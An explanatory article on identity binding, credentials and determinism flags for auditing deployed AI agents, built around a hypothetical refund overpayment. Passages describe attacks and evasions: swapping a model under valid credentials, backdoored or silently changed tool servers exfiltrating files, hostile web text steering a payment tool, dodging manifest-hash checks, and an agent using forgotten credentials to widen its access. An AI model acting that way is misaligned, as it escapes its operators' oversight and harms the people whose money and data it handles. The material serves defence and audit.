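# Identity binding and determinism flags for deployed AI agents

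## What the two properties are and why an auditor needs them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and an ordinary program around the model carries them out. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. When an agent does something it should not have, an investigator wants to know which agent acted, on whose authority, and whether running it again would show the same behaviour. Identity binding ties an agent's actions to an identity that outsiders can verify. A determinism flag is an entry in the agent's record indicating how repeatable a given step is expected to be.

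### How an agent runs

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to the company that hosts it. The model produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

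A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the earlier conversation each time it queries the model, so a wrong figure at step 3 is part of the input at step 4 and at the steps after that. (Up to a point. When the conversation grows too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter stand-in, and from then on the model's input is no longer the full history. Anyone who later wants to reconstruct what text the model received needs to know when that happened.)

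Anthropic's *How tool use works* emphasizes that the model never executes anything itself. It emits a request, and other code performs the operation. So a wrong payment can start in the model's text, in the program that reads the text, or in the payment tool. Usually the developer's own program runs the tool. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers. The developer's program normally receives information about the call only after it is over, so anything the developer logs about that step is second-hand.

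A firm will often run many copies of the same agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call each copy an agent instance, meaning the model and its surrounding software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. They compare it to a running program with a process number. They also warn that one piece of hardware can process requests from several instances together. An auditor who knows which computer did the work may therefore not know which instance did.

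In a hypothetical case, a shop runs 40 instances of a refund agent. A clerk asks for a refund of 480 euros. One instance calls the payment tool, and the customer receives 4,800 euros.

### Hashes, signatures, tokens and temperature

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing "480" to "4,800" gives one that looks entirely unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different inputs produce the same hash. The function works on exact bytes, so even a reordered field or an extra space changes the result, and programs that hash records therefore first write them in one agreed form.

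A key pair is two mathematically related numbers, a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature is evidence that somebody with the secret key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the message is true or that the right person had the key when it was signed.

An access token (unrelated to the tokens a model produces) is a string that a program sends with a request to gain access to a service. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it. If all 40 refund agents send the same one, the payment service cannot tell them apart.

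*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs on four levels by how hard they are to tamper with. The first level is a log that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. The fourth is a log with signed entries, which outsiders can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

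The last two terms, sampling and temperature, concern the model. At each token the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. The draw is sampling. Temperature, $T$, is a number that divides the scores first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The database company Neo4j gives an example with three candidate words, whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The leading word's probability rises to 86.7% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at temperature 2. Temperature changes the probabilities but not the order of the candidates. The chance that two independent draws pick the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is about 51% at temperature 1 and 77% at 0.5. These figures are for a single word, and a reply may contain hundreds.

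Temperature 0 conventionally means always taking the top candidate, but a little randomness remains because of computer arithmetic and the way servers group requests. Anthropic warned in its 2025 developer reference that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. The setting is also disappearing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only value callers may set for that earlier model.

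### Identity binding

Identity binding links an agent's actions to an identity in a way that others can check. The literature uses the idea in two senses, which are easy to confuse because both seem to answer "who did this?"

For Chan and colleagues, identity means a legal identity, and binding authenticates a person or company and links it to an agent, an instance or its actions, much as number plates and a registry connect a car to its driver. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, instead ties identity cryptographically to the model and every tool the agent can call. If the model or the set of tools changes, the agent's credential (the data it presents to show which agent it is or what it may do) becomes invalid until a human or an organisation reauthorises it. Zhou's motivating example is an attack in which an agent certified to generate code and run tests adds a web browser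 from a plugin marketplace, and its old certificate still works under existing schemes.

Either kind of link can hold while the other fails. If someone at the shop quietly swaps the refund agent's model for a cheaper one, the shop is still the right principal, but the agent is no longer the one it tested. Hashes could also identify an agent's exact model and tools even if nobody admits to running it.

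*AgentLedger PoB* (Dembowski, 2026) has separate fields for the agent's public key (`agent_id`) and for the person or organisation that authorised the key pair (`principal_id`). It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body behind many of the internet's technical standards), and it expired in October 2026. Keeping the two fields separate is right, because "the agent's identity" is too vague for an audit. Every claim of binding should specify whether it ties the action to a key, to the model and tools, or to a principal.

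### The determinism flag

A process is deterministic if the same complete input always gives exactly the same output. Repeatability is a weaker, measurable property. It is the rate at which repeated runs agree, under stated conditions and at a stated level of comparison. The level matters because two runs of the refund agent might word the note to the customer differently and still call the payment tool with the same amount, in which case their actions agree but their text does not.

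*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing an agent's failure to particular steps, compares actions and reports how often they match on replay. It does not guarantee a match, because the output of hosted models varies. The same work found that a model running locally, on one request at a time and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), replayed exactly. Whether a step repeats therefore depends on the set-up, and a flag can record whether it does.

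A determinism flag is a field in an agent's record that states whether the operator expects a step to repeat, under what conditions, and on what evidence. This is a working definition, since no standard seems to define the term. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated August 2026, proposes a common log format for agents and requires an `agent_id` in every record, but its mandatory and optional fields include nothing on determinism or repeatability. It is also one company's proposal, not a standard. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached final draft and that its European counterpart was still out for enquiry. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an information model for logging events and does not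 mention repeatability.

Close relatives of the flag already exist. Zhou's certificates have a field that declares an agent's reproducibility as full, statistical or none. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) prints an event from a real run in which a request to a Claude model carries the entry `"deterministic": true`, next to a temperature of 0.0. The entry relies on the system storing each reply and, on replay, serving the stored copy instead of calling the model again. Nakajima states that the same prompt can yield different replies, and explicitly limits the claim of determinism to replay, excluding fresh runs of the agent.

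The entry may refer to replay, or it may only mark the temperature setting; the printed event does not show which. Either way, an investigator who found it in a log without having the paper would probably conclude that the model would give the same answer if asked again, which Nakajima denies. The definition above includes conditions and evidence because a bare true or false is not enough. "Temperature zero" is not enough evidence either, especially for a model whose callers have to omit the setting.

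Nor is the flag a mark of quality. A step can repeat perfectly and pay out ten times too much on every run.

### Assurance

An assurance property is a claim about a system, backed by evidence that someone other than the operator can check. In *Agent Action Receipts*, another Internet-Draft, Sahu (2026) complains that the operator whose conduct is in question writes the ordinary application logs and can edit them. Sahu's proposed test is whether a person who distrusts the provider of a record can still verify it.

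Both properties can meet that test or fail it. "Instance 17 sent this payment request" is a claim, and a signature on the request, from a key that only instance 17 could use, is evidence for it. "This step repeats" is also a claim. The evidence for it would be a set of repeated runs, with their inputs, conditions and results, that an outsider could inspect and preferably run again. This evidence is less clear-cut than a signature, which either verifies or does not. Repeated runs yield a rate, and a rate from ten runs is weaker evidence than one from a thousand.

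Such evidence establishes only a narrow set of facts. Toraman writes in an August 2026 draft on signed receipts for agent actions that a receipt does not show that the agent was correct, safe or wise, or even that its recorded inputs were true.

An operator also has to collect the evidence before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability (establishing compliance and responsibility) from auditability (the property of a system that makes this possible). They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant records, compliance with the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. Suppose the shop had a rule that no instance may refund more than 2,000 euros in a day. If the log had no instance identifier, nobody could say afterwards whether an instance had broken the rule.

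### Why one property does not give the other

Good identification and good reproducibility are independent, so the refund agent can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The step repeats | The step does not repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Known agent** | Instance 17 signs its calls with its own key. The step is the program's conversion of euros into cents, which is plain arithmetic. | Instance 17 signs its calls with its own key. The step is a hosted model's choice of the refund amount, sampled at temperature 1. |
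| **Unknown agent** | All 40 instances share one access token and keep no separate identifiers. The step is a choice by a model on the shop's own machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. | All 40 instances share one access token and keep no separate identifiers. The step is a hosted model's choice of the refund amount, sampled at temperature 1. |

If the instances share a token, the shop can't tell which one to switch off, even if the step is repeatable and it can reproduce the overpayment at will. A signing key identifies the instance, but if the step isn't repeatable, the shop may never see the fault again.

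Although the two properties are independent, the evidence for determinism depends partly on the evidence for identity. To test whether a step repeats, an investigator has to rerun the same model with the same tools, which requires a trustworthy record of what they were. Without that record, a measured rate is of little use because the investigator can't tell which configuration it describes.

### What an investigator would ask about the refund

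- Which of the 40 instances sent the payment request, and could another program holding the same token have sent it?
- Who stood behind the request: this clerk, someone using the clerk's account, or only "the shop"? Did that authority extend to 4,800 euros?
- Which model, instructions and tools was the instance running at that moment, and were they the ones the shop had approved?
- What text did the model receive, and did it contain 480 or 4,800?
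- Did the wrong figure first appear in the model's output, in the program that read the output, or inside the payment tool?
- If the shop sent the same request again, would the model choose 4,800 again? Always, or one time in a thousand?
- Would the other 39 instances do the same?
- Has anyone changed, removed or reordered the log entries since the payment, and how could a person outside the shop tell?

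## How an agent proves which agent it is

After the 4,800-euro refund, the shop first wants to know which of its 40 instances sent the payment request. A name in a log doesn't prove which one did, because any program that can write to the log can write "instance 17". The shop has to decide what its names refer to, and then the payment service needs evidence from the caller of which instance it is.

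### What an identifier can name

"The refund agent" could mean a product that many shops run, one installation of it, one running copy (an instance), one conversation, or a helper that exists for a single job. Suppose the shop has installed the product twice, with 30 instances for its German site and 10 for its Irish one. Each instance handles several sessions a day, and each session is one continuous conversation with a clerk. For some refunds, the instance also starts a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrow task such as issuing the payment.

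| The log identifies | What the shop learns | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The product | A copy of this software sent the request | Which of the 40 instances it was, or whether the copy was the shop's at all |
| The deployment (one installation with its own settings) | One of the 30 German instances sent it | Which one, so all 30 have to stop while the shop looks |
| The instance | Instance 17 sent it | Which of the day's conversations led to the payment |
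| The session | The request came out of the conversation about 480 euros | Whether the main agent or a sub-agent sent it |
| The sub-agent | A helper started at 14:02 for this refund sent it | Where the helper came from, unless the log also names its session and instance |

An audit log needs an identifier for every level that applies, each linked to the one above, because the most specific identifier is not always the most useful. A sub-agent may exist for four seconds, and its identifier is then meaningless unless the log also shows what started it.

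How permanent the names should be is an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a unique, temporary identity for each agent, tied to claims such as a signature over its current code and model, which services check at every critical operation. The shop can use both kinds of name, since a deployment can keep one for years while the instances and sub-agents under it get temporary ones.

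Many systems already log a session or request number, but Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, warns against treating it as an identity. A number that groups requests does not by itself show who sent them, and one session can run over several network connections, each of which needs its own proof.

None of the five levels identifies a principal, either. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consultancy Infosys, describes agents that act for several principals within a single task, so even a perfect record of the sub-agent would not show whose authority it was using.

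### Issuing and using a credential

A workload is a running program. Under workload identity, the platform that runs the program gives it a credential, so nobody has to put a password in a file. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used framework for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://shop.example/refund/de/17`. Instance 17 would get and use its credential as follows.

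1. The platform checks the program. Instance 17 starts up and asks a SPIRE helper on the same machine for a credential. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, reads facts such as its user account and container image (the packaged software it started from), and looks for an entry that an administrator has registered for those facts. The helper has already shown SPIRE's central server which machine it runs on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
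2. The platform issues the credential. The central server signs a certificate containing the instance's name, a public key and an expiry time, by default one hour away. The matching secret key stays on the instance's machine.
3. The agent uses it. When the model asks for a payment, the program around the model contacts the payment service and uses the secret key, either to open the connection or to sign the request.
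4. The service verifies it. It checks the platform's signature on the certificate, the expiry time, and that the caller really has the secret key. Then it decides whether this name may make payments, which is a separate decision.
5. The credential expires. The helper fetches a replacement before that happens, and any stolen copy of the old one stops working.

Expiry limits the damage from theft. Someone who steals a one-hour credential at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, compared with six months for a key valid for a year.

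The administrator's entries in step 1 determine how specific an identity is. If all 30 German instances start from the same image under the same account and match one entry, SPIRE gives them all the same name. That name identifies only the deployment, however strong the cryptography is. To identify instance 17, the shop has to register a fact that distinguishes it from the others, such as its container name.

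The program around the model holds the secret key, and the model does not need to see it. A valid signature therefore shows that instance 17's program sent the request, but not whether the model chose 4,800 or the program misread 480. Checking the container image also does not cover a model that another company hosts, so binding an identity to the model and tools takes further work.

### What a thief can do with a copied token

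An ordinary access token is called a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it. Tokens get copied in routine ways, such as when a program prints its requests to a log. The remedy is proof of possession, which requires the caller to show that it also holds a secret key belonging to the token. An early method, Token Binding, failed. *Sender-constrained tokens* (2026), from the login-software company WorkOS, compares the two surviving methods, mutual TLS and DPoP.

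SPIFFE alone does not guarantee proof of possession, because only one of its two forms of credential requires it. The certificate described above is useless without its secret key, but the other form, a signed JSON Web Token, is a bearer token. A thief who copies the token can use it, though only at the service it names and, with SPIRE's default settings, for no more than five minutes.

In TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity by sending its certificate and signing a hash of the messages exchanged so far. Those messages include fresh random numbers from both sides, so a thief cannot reuse the signature on another connection. With OAuth, the common standard for issuing access tokens, the issuer can put a hash of the client's certificate into the token. The payment service then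 rejects the token on any connection opened with a different certificate. A thief who copies both the token and the certificate, which is public, still cannot use the token without the client's private key.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) moves the proof from the connection to each request. This helps where client certificates are awkward to manage, or where a proxy sits between the agent and the service. With each request, the agent sends a signed statement containing the HTTP method (such as POST), the address of the service, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The token contains a hash of the agent's public key. The service checks that the key matches the token, that the method and address match the request, and that the statement is recent. It can also store the unique numbers and reject any request that reuses one.

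A counterfeit or compromised service can receive a token and then present it elsewhere. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* partly to prevent this. Limiting each token to one named service would also prevent it, but the standard calls that "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, nevertheless includes tokens limited this way among the things organisations can implement today. Both are probably right, because the technology exists but many firms find it too much trouble.

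| Credential | Thief has only the copied token | Thief also has the secret key |
|---|---|---|
| API key (a fixed string that opens an account with a service) | Can act as the agent until someone cancels the key | No separate secret key exists |
| SPIFFE signed token | Can call the named service until the token expires | The agent has no secret key of its own for this token |
| Token tied to a mutual TLS certificate | Cannot use it | Can act as the agent until the certificate or token expires |
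| DPoP token | Cannot use it | Can act as the agent until the token expires, or longer by renewing it |

DPoP's signed statement does not cover the body of the request, which leaves refunds open to tampering. A thief who controls a proxy on the way to the payment service can intercept a request, attach its unused statement to a new body that changes the refund from 480 to 4,800, and still pass every DPoP check. A thief who controls the agent's program for a minute can also make it sign statements dated in the future, unless the service requires each statement to include a fresh random number that the service issued.

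Neither method helps against an intruder who stays inside the running program, because the intruder can have the program send requests without copying the key. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent these requests.

Mutual TLS and DPoP also leave different evidence for an auditor. A mutual TLS handshake authenticates the agent to the payment service at the time but doesn't sign the request, so the only record afterwards is the service's own log entry. With DPoP, the service can store the signed statement, and an outsider can verify it later. The statement would show that the holder of instance 17's key prepared a call to the payment address at 14:03, but not the amount. To prove the amount, the agent also has to sign the request body or a hash of it, which another standard, HTTP Message Signatures, allows.

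### Practices that break the link

All of this assumes that each agent has its own credential, but agents often don't. In the August post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST say early agent deployments are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades.

The simplest way is to share a password. People give agents their own personal or work credentials because that is the quickest way to give them access. If the clerk does this, the payment service records the clerk as the sender of the 4,800-euro refund. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online login, told NIST in comments that an agent using a person's credentials looks exactly like that person in the logs. Neither the clerk nor the shop can prove whether the clerk or the agent sent the refund. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny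 its own action. NIST singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it.

NIST points out that long-lived API keys do not prove identity, since anyone with the key can call the service. They also usually give broad access, and people leave them in configuration files, notes and logs. If the 40 refund instances share one key, the shop can't cancel it for instance 17 alone. Cancelling it stops all 40, so a busy shop has good reason to delay.

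Many developers like to run an agent on their work computer under their own account, and this may be the hardest practice to give up. The agent can then open whatever the employee can, and the operating system attributes its commands to the employee. This also undermines the SPIFFE procedure when the platform identifies programs by user account, because the agent and the employee share one. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access. If the sandbox gave the agent its own account, the log would also distinguish the agent's commands from the employee's.

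Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An agent can also ask the user for a password in the middle of a task, using a feature of the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools) for requesting further input. The protocol's specification includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user trying to help can still type in a password.

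NIST proposes treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Companies can mostly do this internally with existing tools, and NIST names SPIFFE, OAuth and DPoP. Consumer agents are harder to identify, because a shop has little control over an agent that a customer brings and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group behind password-free login, is working on agent credentials that link to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as at an early stage.

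### What NIST has published so far

Some of the guidance is finished. Galluzzo and Regenscheid drafted recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, and NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on 15 September. The guidelines cover tokens in general, so they apply to agents but don't address them specifically.

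Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. A sequel on the principles behind durable agent design was promised in the August post, and on 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. These blog posts are non-binding advice.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, has a more ambitious plan to build one for agent identity and publish a practice guide with the details. Its concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that still called the project "planned". In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI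 Agent Identity and Authorization* page listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI", which is useful to know when searching for it. The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback with no fixed deadline.

Even the finished guide would have a limited scope, because Booth and colleagues restrict the first phase to agents inside enterprises and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the shop's own 40 instances but not a customer's shopping agent that asks one of them for a refund.

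### Valid credentials for the wrong job

Suppose the shop gives every instance its own short-lived credential with proof of possession. The payment company serves many shops, each a tenant, meaning a customer with its own separate area in a shared system. Instance 17 receives permission to refund order 1001. Because of a bug or tampered instructions, it presents that permission with a request to refund order 1002. If the payment service checks only that the permission is authentic, the key matches and the connection is secure, it will refund order 1002.

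Okutomi calls this context diversion, meaning that a service accepts valid credentials for a different service, tenant, agent, task or target than it intended. This happens because each check establishes only that one item is genuine, and no check establishes that the items belong to the same job.

The proposed remedy is a single decision at the receiving end. The service starts from its own expected values, which come from its own policy or from sources it has chosen to trust. Whatever the caller sends about itself counts only as an observed value, to compare against them. Okutomi numbers eight things to check, from D0 to D7:

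- D0 to D2 cover the live connection and the party at the other end, the platform's attestation (a signed statement about what is running) if the service requires one, and whether the permission and proof belong to this connection.
- D3 is the service, tenant and environment. A permission for the shop's test area fails here if the request reaches the live one.
- D4 is the agent instance that is acting, as distinct from the machine it runs on.
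- D5 is the task or delegation, and D6 is the tool, resource or operation that the request affects. The attempt to use order 1001's permission on order 1002 should fail on one of these.
- D7 is what the caller may do, which could include a limit on the amount.

If any required comparison fails, the service refuses the request. Unless its rules explicitly allow it, the service may not accept a near match by comparing display names or using a model to interpret what the caller meant. This restriction seems wise, since a model that is good at inferring what people mean is also easy to manipulate.

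The difficulty is getting the expected values from an independent source. The payment service can reject order 1002 only if it has information from somewhere other than instance 17 that this task concerns order 1001. The shop's order system could supply that, but someone has to build and maintain the connection. The overpayment is harder to catch because the shop, instance, customer and order were all correct and only the amount was wrong. The check would have caught it only if the service had 480 euros as the expected amount or a limit below 4,800 euros.

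Okutomi requires the service's result to list "non-claims", which are things a successful check does not prove. These include that the action was correct, that it took place, and that anyone can attribute it afterwards. Proof of possession also cannot distinguish a sub-agent from the instance that created it if the creator kept a copy of the sub-agent's secret key. A service that must tell them apart needs evidence that the creator has no access to the key.

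The check is also only a proposal. It appears in an individual Internet-Draft, which is not a standard and, like all such drafts, carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. The July 2026 version of Okutomi's draft expires on 31 January 2027. It doesn't define message formats, so each protocol would need further specifications for them. DPoP, by contrast, is a published standard that has been through IETF review.

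### Anchoring identity in hardware

Software keys are easy to create, so one operator can mount a Sybil attack by inventing thousands of agents, each with a valid key and a clean history. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes making this attack expensive by tying each identity to a physical device. That version of the draft expired on 16 October 2026.

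The scheme relies on security chips, such as the Trusted Platform Module found in many computers. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. To enrol, an agent proves that it has access to the chip. The registry stores a hash of the public key and rejects a second identity for the same device, so registering a thousand fake agents would require a thousand devices.

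Drake sorts identities into five tiers by the strength of this evidence. Physical security chips are at the top, followed by USB security keys and smart cards, then the secure enclaves built into some processors. Virtual chips, which cloud software simulates, are fourth, and keys with no hardware protection are last. Drake acknowledges that whoever runs the cloud machine can create as many virtual chips as they like. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, so their protection depends on trusting the cloud company.

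The rule of one identity per device also works badly for the refund agents. If all 40 run on one server with one chip, the chip can attest to only one identity. The shop could buy 39 more devices or register the other 39 agents at the lowest tier. Otherwise all 40 share an identity, and the investigator can't tell which one was responsible.

An investigator also has to check which tier a record refers to, because one identity can have several devices. The registry entry gives the highest tier that any active device has reached, while the token the agent presents gives the tier of the device it used most recently. Only the token is relevant to the disputed payment, so the shop needs to have kept it, or at least the tier recorded in it.

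The larger weakness is that a chip identifies a machine, whatever software runs on it. Drake accepts this, comparing the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department", and leaves other services to monitor behaviour. But those services would attach an agent's reputation to its permanent identity, which can stay the same even if all the software changes. The shop could replace instance 17's model, instructions and payment tool, and the new agent would still have the old one's record of 10,000 correct refunds.

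## Binding the identity to the model, code and tools

A key keeps working when the agent behind it changes. If an engineer gives instance 17 a cheaper model, new instructions and a web browser on Tuesday, the payment service gets the same valid proof of identity on Wednesday as on Monday. The log will record that instance 17 sent Wednesday's refund, even though its configuration is no longer the one the shop tested.

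The change may also be an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) includes among its threats an attacker who replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. Preventing this requires a credential that depends on the agent's components, so that it stops working when they change.

### A certificate that lists the agent's parts

In March 2026 Zhou proposed a "capability-bound certificate", an extension of X.509, the format that websites use for their certificates. For an agent $v$ it has ten parts:

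| Part | Contents | For instance 17 |
|---|---|---|
| $id_v$, $id_{par(v)}$ | Names of the agent and of its parent, which issued the certificate | Instance 17; the shop |
| $pk_v$ | The agent's public key | The key that matches its secret key |
| $\mu_v$ | Model binding: provider, model name, version | The hosted model the shop tested |
| $\sigma_v$ | Skills manifest: one entry per tool | Order lookup, payment, email |
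| $\kappa_v$ | Trust limits | May use the payment credential; may create one level of sub-agents |
| $\rho_v$ | Reproducibility commitment | "Statistical", with its settings |
| $t_s$, $t_e$ | Start and end of validity | One week |
| $sig$ | The issuer's signature over the rest | The shop's signature |

The model binding is only three pieces of text, but it can expose a careless swap. In one of Zhou's tests, the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent was calling Claude Haiku 4.5, and comparing the two names revealed the mismatch. This comparison requires someone to see which model the agent actually calls. Zhou's published verification procedure checks the certificate's signatures, tools, trust limits and revocation status, but not the model. Zhou also lists model substitution among the attacks that go undetected unless someone reruns the model and compares the output. The model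 field is therefore best read as a declaration by whoever requested the certificate.

The trust limits specify the most sensitive class of credential the agent may use, how many further levels of sub-agents it may create, which models it may use, and how many requests it may send in a given time. Sub-agents inherit these limits, and any changes can only narrow them.

In the reproducibility commitment, "full" means that a rerun with the same context and seed gives exactly the same output, and "statistical" means that the share of matching characters stays above a threshold. An agent that commits to "none" drops one tier and loses access to the more sensitive credentials. The incentive is sensible, but one level for a whole agent is coarse. For example, the refund agent always converts euros into cents the same way, but its model may choose a different amount on a rerun.

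### The manifest hash and the access rule

Each tool in the manifest has an identifier $sid_i$, a version $ver_i$, a hash $h_i$ and a set of permissions $P_i$. The issuer computes a single hash over all $n$ entries:

$$H_v^{cert} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i, ver_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

"Canonical" means that the program first sorts the entries and encodes them in one fixed format. When the agent asks for access at time $t$, the verifier computes the hash again from the tools the agent has then, $S_v(t)$:

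$$H_v(t) = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(S_v(t))\big)$$

It allows access only if $H_v(t) = H_v^{cert}$. The model is not part of this hash, so a new model leaves it unchanged.

With invented hashes, the rule would work on the refund agent as follows.

1. The shop certifies instance 17 with order lookup 2.1, payment 1.4 and email 3.0. The manifest hash begins `9a41`.
2. At 10:00 the agent asks for the payment credential. The verifier hashes the current list of tools, gets `9a41` and allows access.
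3. At 10:20 a clerk adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace.
4. At 10:25 the agent asks for the payment credential again. The list now has four entries and its hash begins `e07c`, so the verifier refuses.
5. The shop either removes the browser or approves it and issues a new certificate.

The refusal also blocks an ordinary refund of 480 euros unrelated to the browser. This is inconvenient but reasonable, because a web page can contain hostile text that changes how the agent uses its payment tool. The rule protects the credential but does not stop the agent from browsing. Between 10:20 and 10:25, instance 17 could open any public page, since that requires no credential from the shop.

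It could also drop the browser at 10:24. Under Zhou's formal rule, one mismatch blocks access from then on, but the published procedure compares only the current hash, so the agent would pass at 10:25. An investigator would need a log of every manifest hash, including those from before the request. Such quick changes are realistic, so checking the manifest once per session is not enough. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that since 30 October 2026 developers can replace an agent's whole tool list mid-session, and that changes to their own tools and outside tool servers take effect at the next model call.

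The procedure hashes the list of tools it is given. If the agent's own program supplies that list, a tampered program can supply the original list instead of the current one. Zhou also built a proxy that stands between the agent and its tools, and in a demonstration it detected an added tool and a modified one. A proxy provides better evidence because it handles the actual calls, but a browser that runs inside the agent's program would bypass it.

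The basic version also requires the agent to show its full list of tools to every verifier, and the shop may not want an outside payment company to see it. Zhou offers another signature type, BBS+, which lets the agent prove that its hash matches the certified one without revealing the entries. Checking then takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1. The agent computes the hash itself in this version, so the verifier depends even more on the agent's program to report it truthfully.

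Updates create most of the ongoing work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year. If each of the 40 instances had its own certificate, the total would be 20,800. The computing time is negligible, as Zhou points out, but a person or organisation must also reauthorise every change, and nobody will read 20,800 approvals carefully. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept any version in a range, such as every 2.x release of a search tool. Both save work but weaken the protection, because a malicious release 2.7 would be accepted. The shop might reasonably accept version ranges for email but require exact versions for payment.

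### Changes that leave the hash the same

For an open-source tool, $h_i$ is the hash of the source code, so editing a single line changes the manifest hash. For a closed tool, the shop has no source code to hash, so $h_i$ covers only the public description, which consists of the tool's name, version and API schema (the inputs it accepts and the outputs it returns). Suppose a company runs the shop's payment tool on its own servers and releases an update that misplaces a decimal point, turning 480 into 4,800. The manifest hash doesn't change if the name, version and schema stay the same.

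*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes a deliberate version of this, in which someone adds a backdoor to a tool server without changing its interface. It also covers attackers who redirect a tool to another server, compromise a library it depends on, or change its behaviour in steps too small to raise an alarm. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After the user approves it, its provider changes it to search the Documents folder for files with financial keywords and upload them. The name and version stay the same, so nobody has to approve it again.

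Even visible changes often go unnoticed. According to *MCP-38*, current clients of the protocol don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, and *ETDI* adds that they typically don't fetch and check the full definition again after the first approval. A manifest hash would catch a changed schema at the next check, and a changed description too if the operator includes the description in the hash. It can't show what code a remote server runs. Neither can signing the tool definitions, since a signature shows who published a definition but not whether the server follows it.

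Zhou acknowledges the problem with closed tools and relies on reruns to catch changes that affect behaviour. Reruns are hard with a payment tool, because each one sends the money again unless the payment company provides a test account.

If an agent has a tool that runs code, its manifest can be complete and accurate yet give little information about what the agent can do. With a command line, for example, instance 17 could download a web page using a one-line command, without having a "browser" tool. Zhou describes such a capability as "formally declared yet semantically unbounded" and recommends either a sandbox that restricts the code or monitoring while it runs. For a refund agent, it is probably better to leave out the command line.

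### Using the program itself as the identity

A certificate describes an agent, but someone who steals the agent's secret key can run a different program under the same description. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called BAID that is meant to prevent this by requiring the running program to prove what it is.

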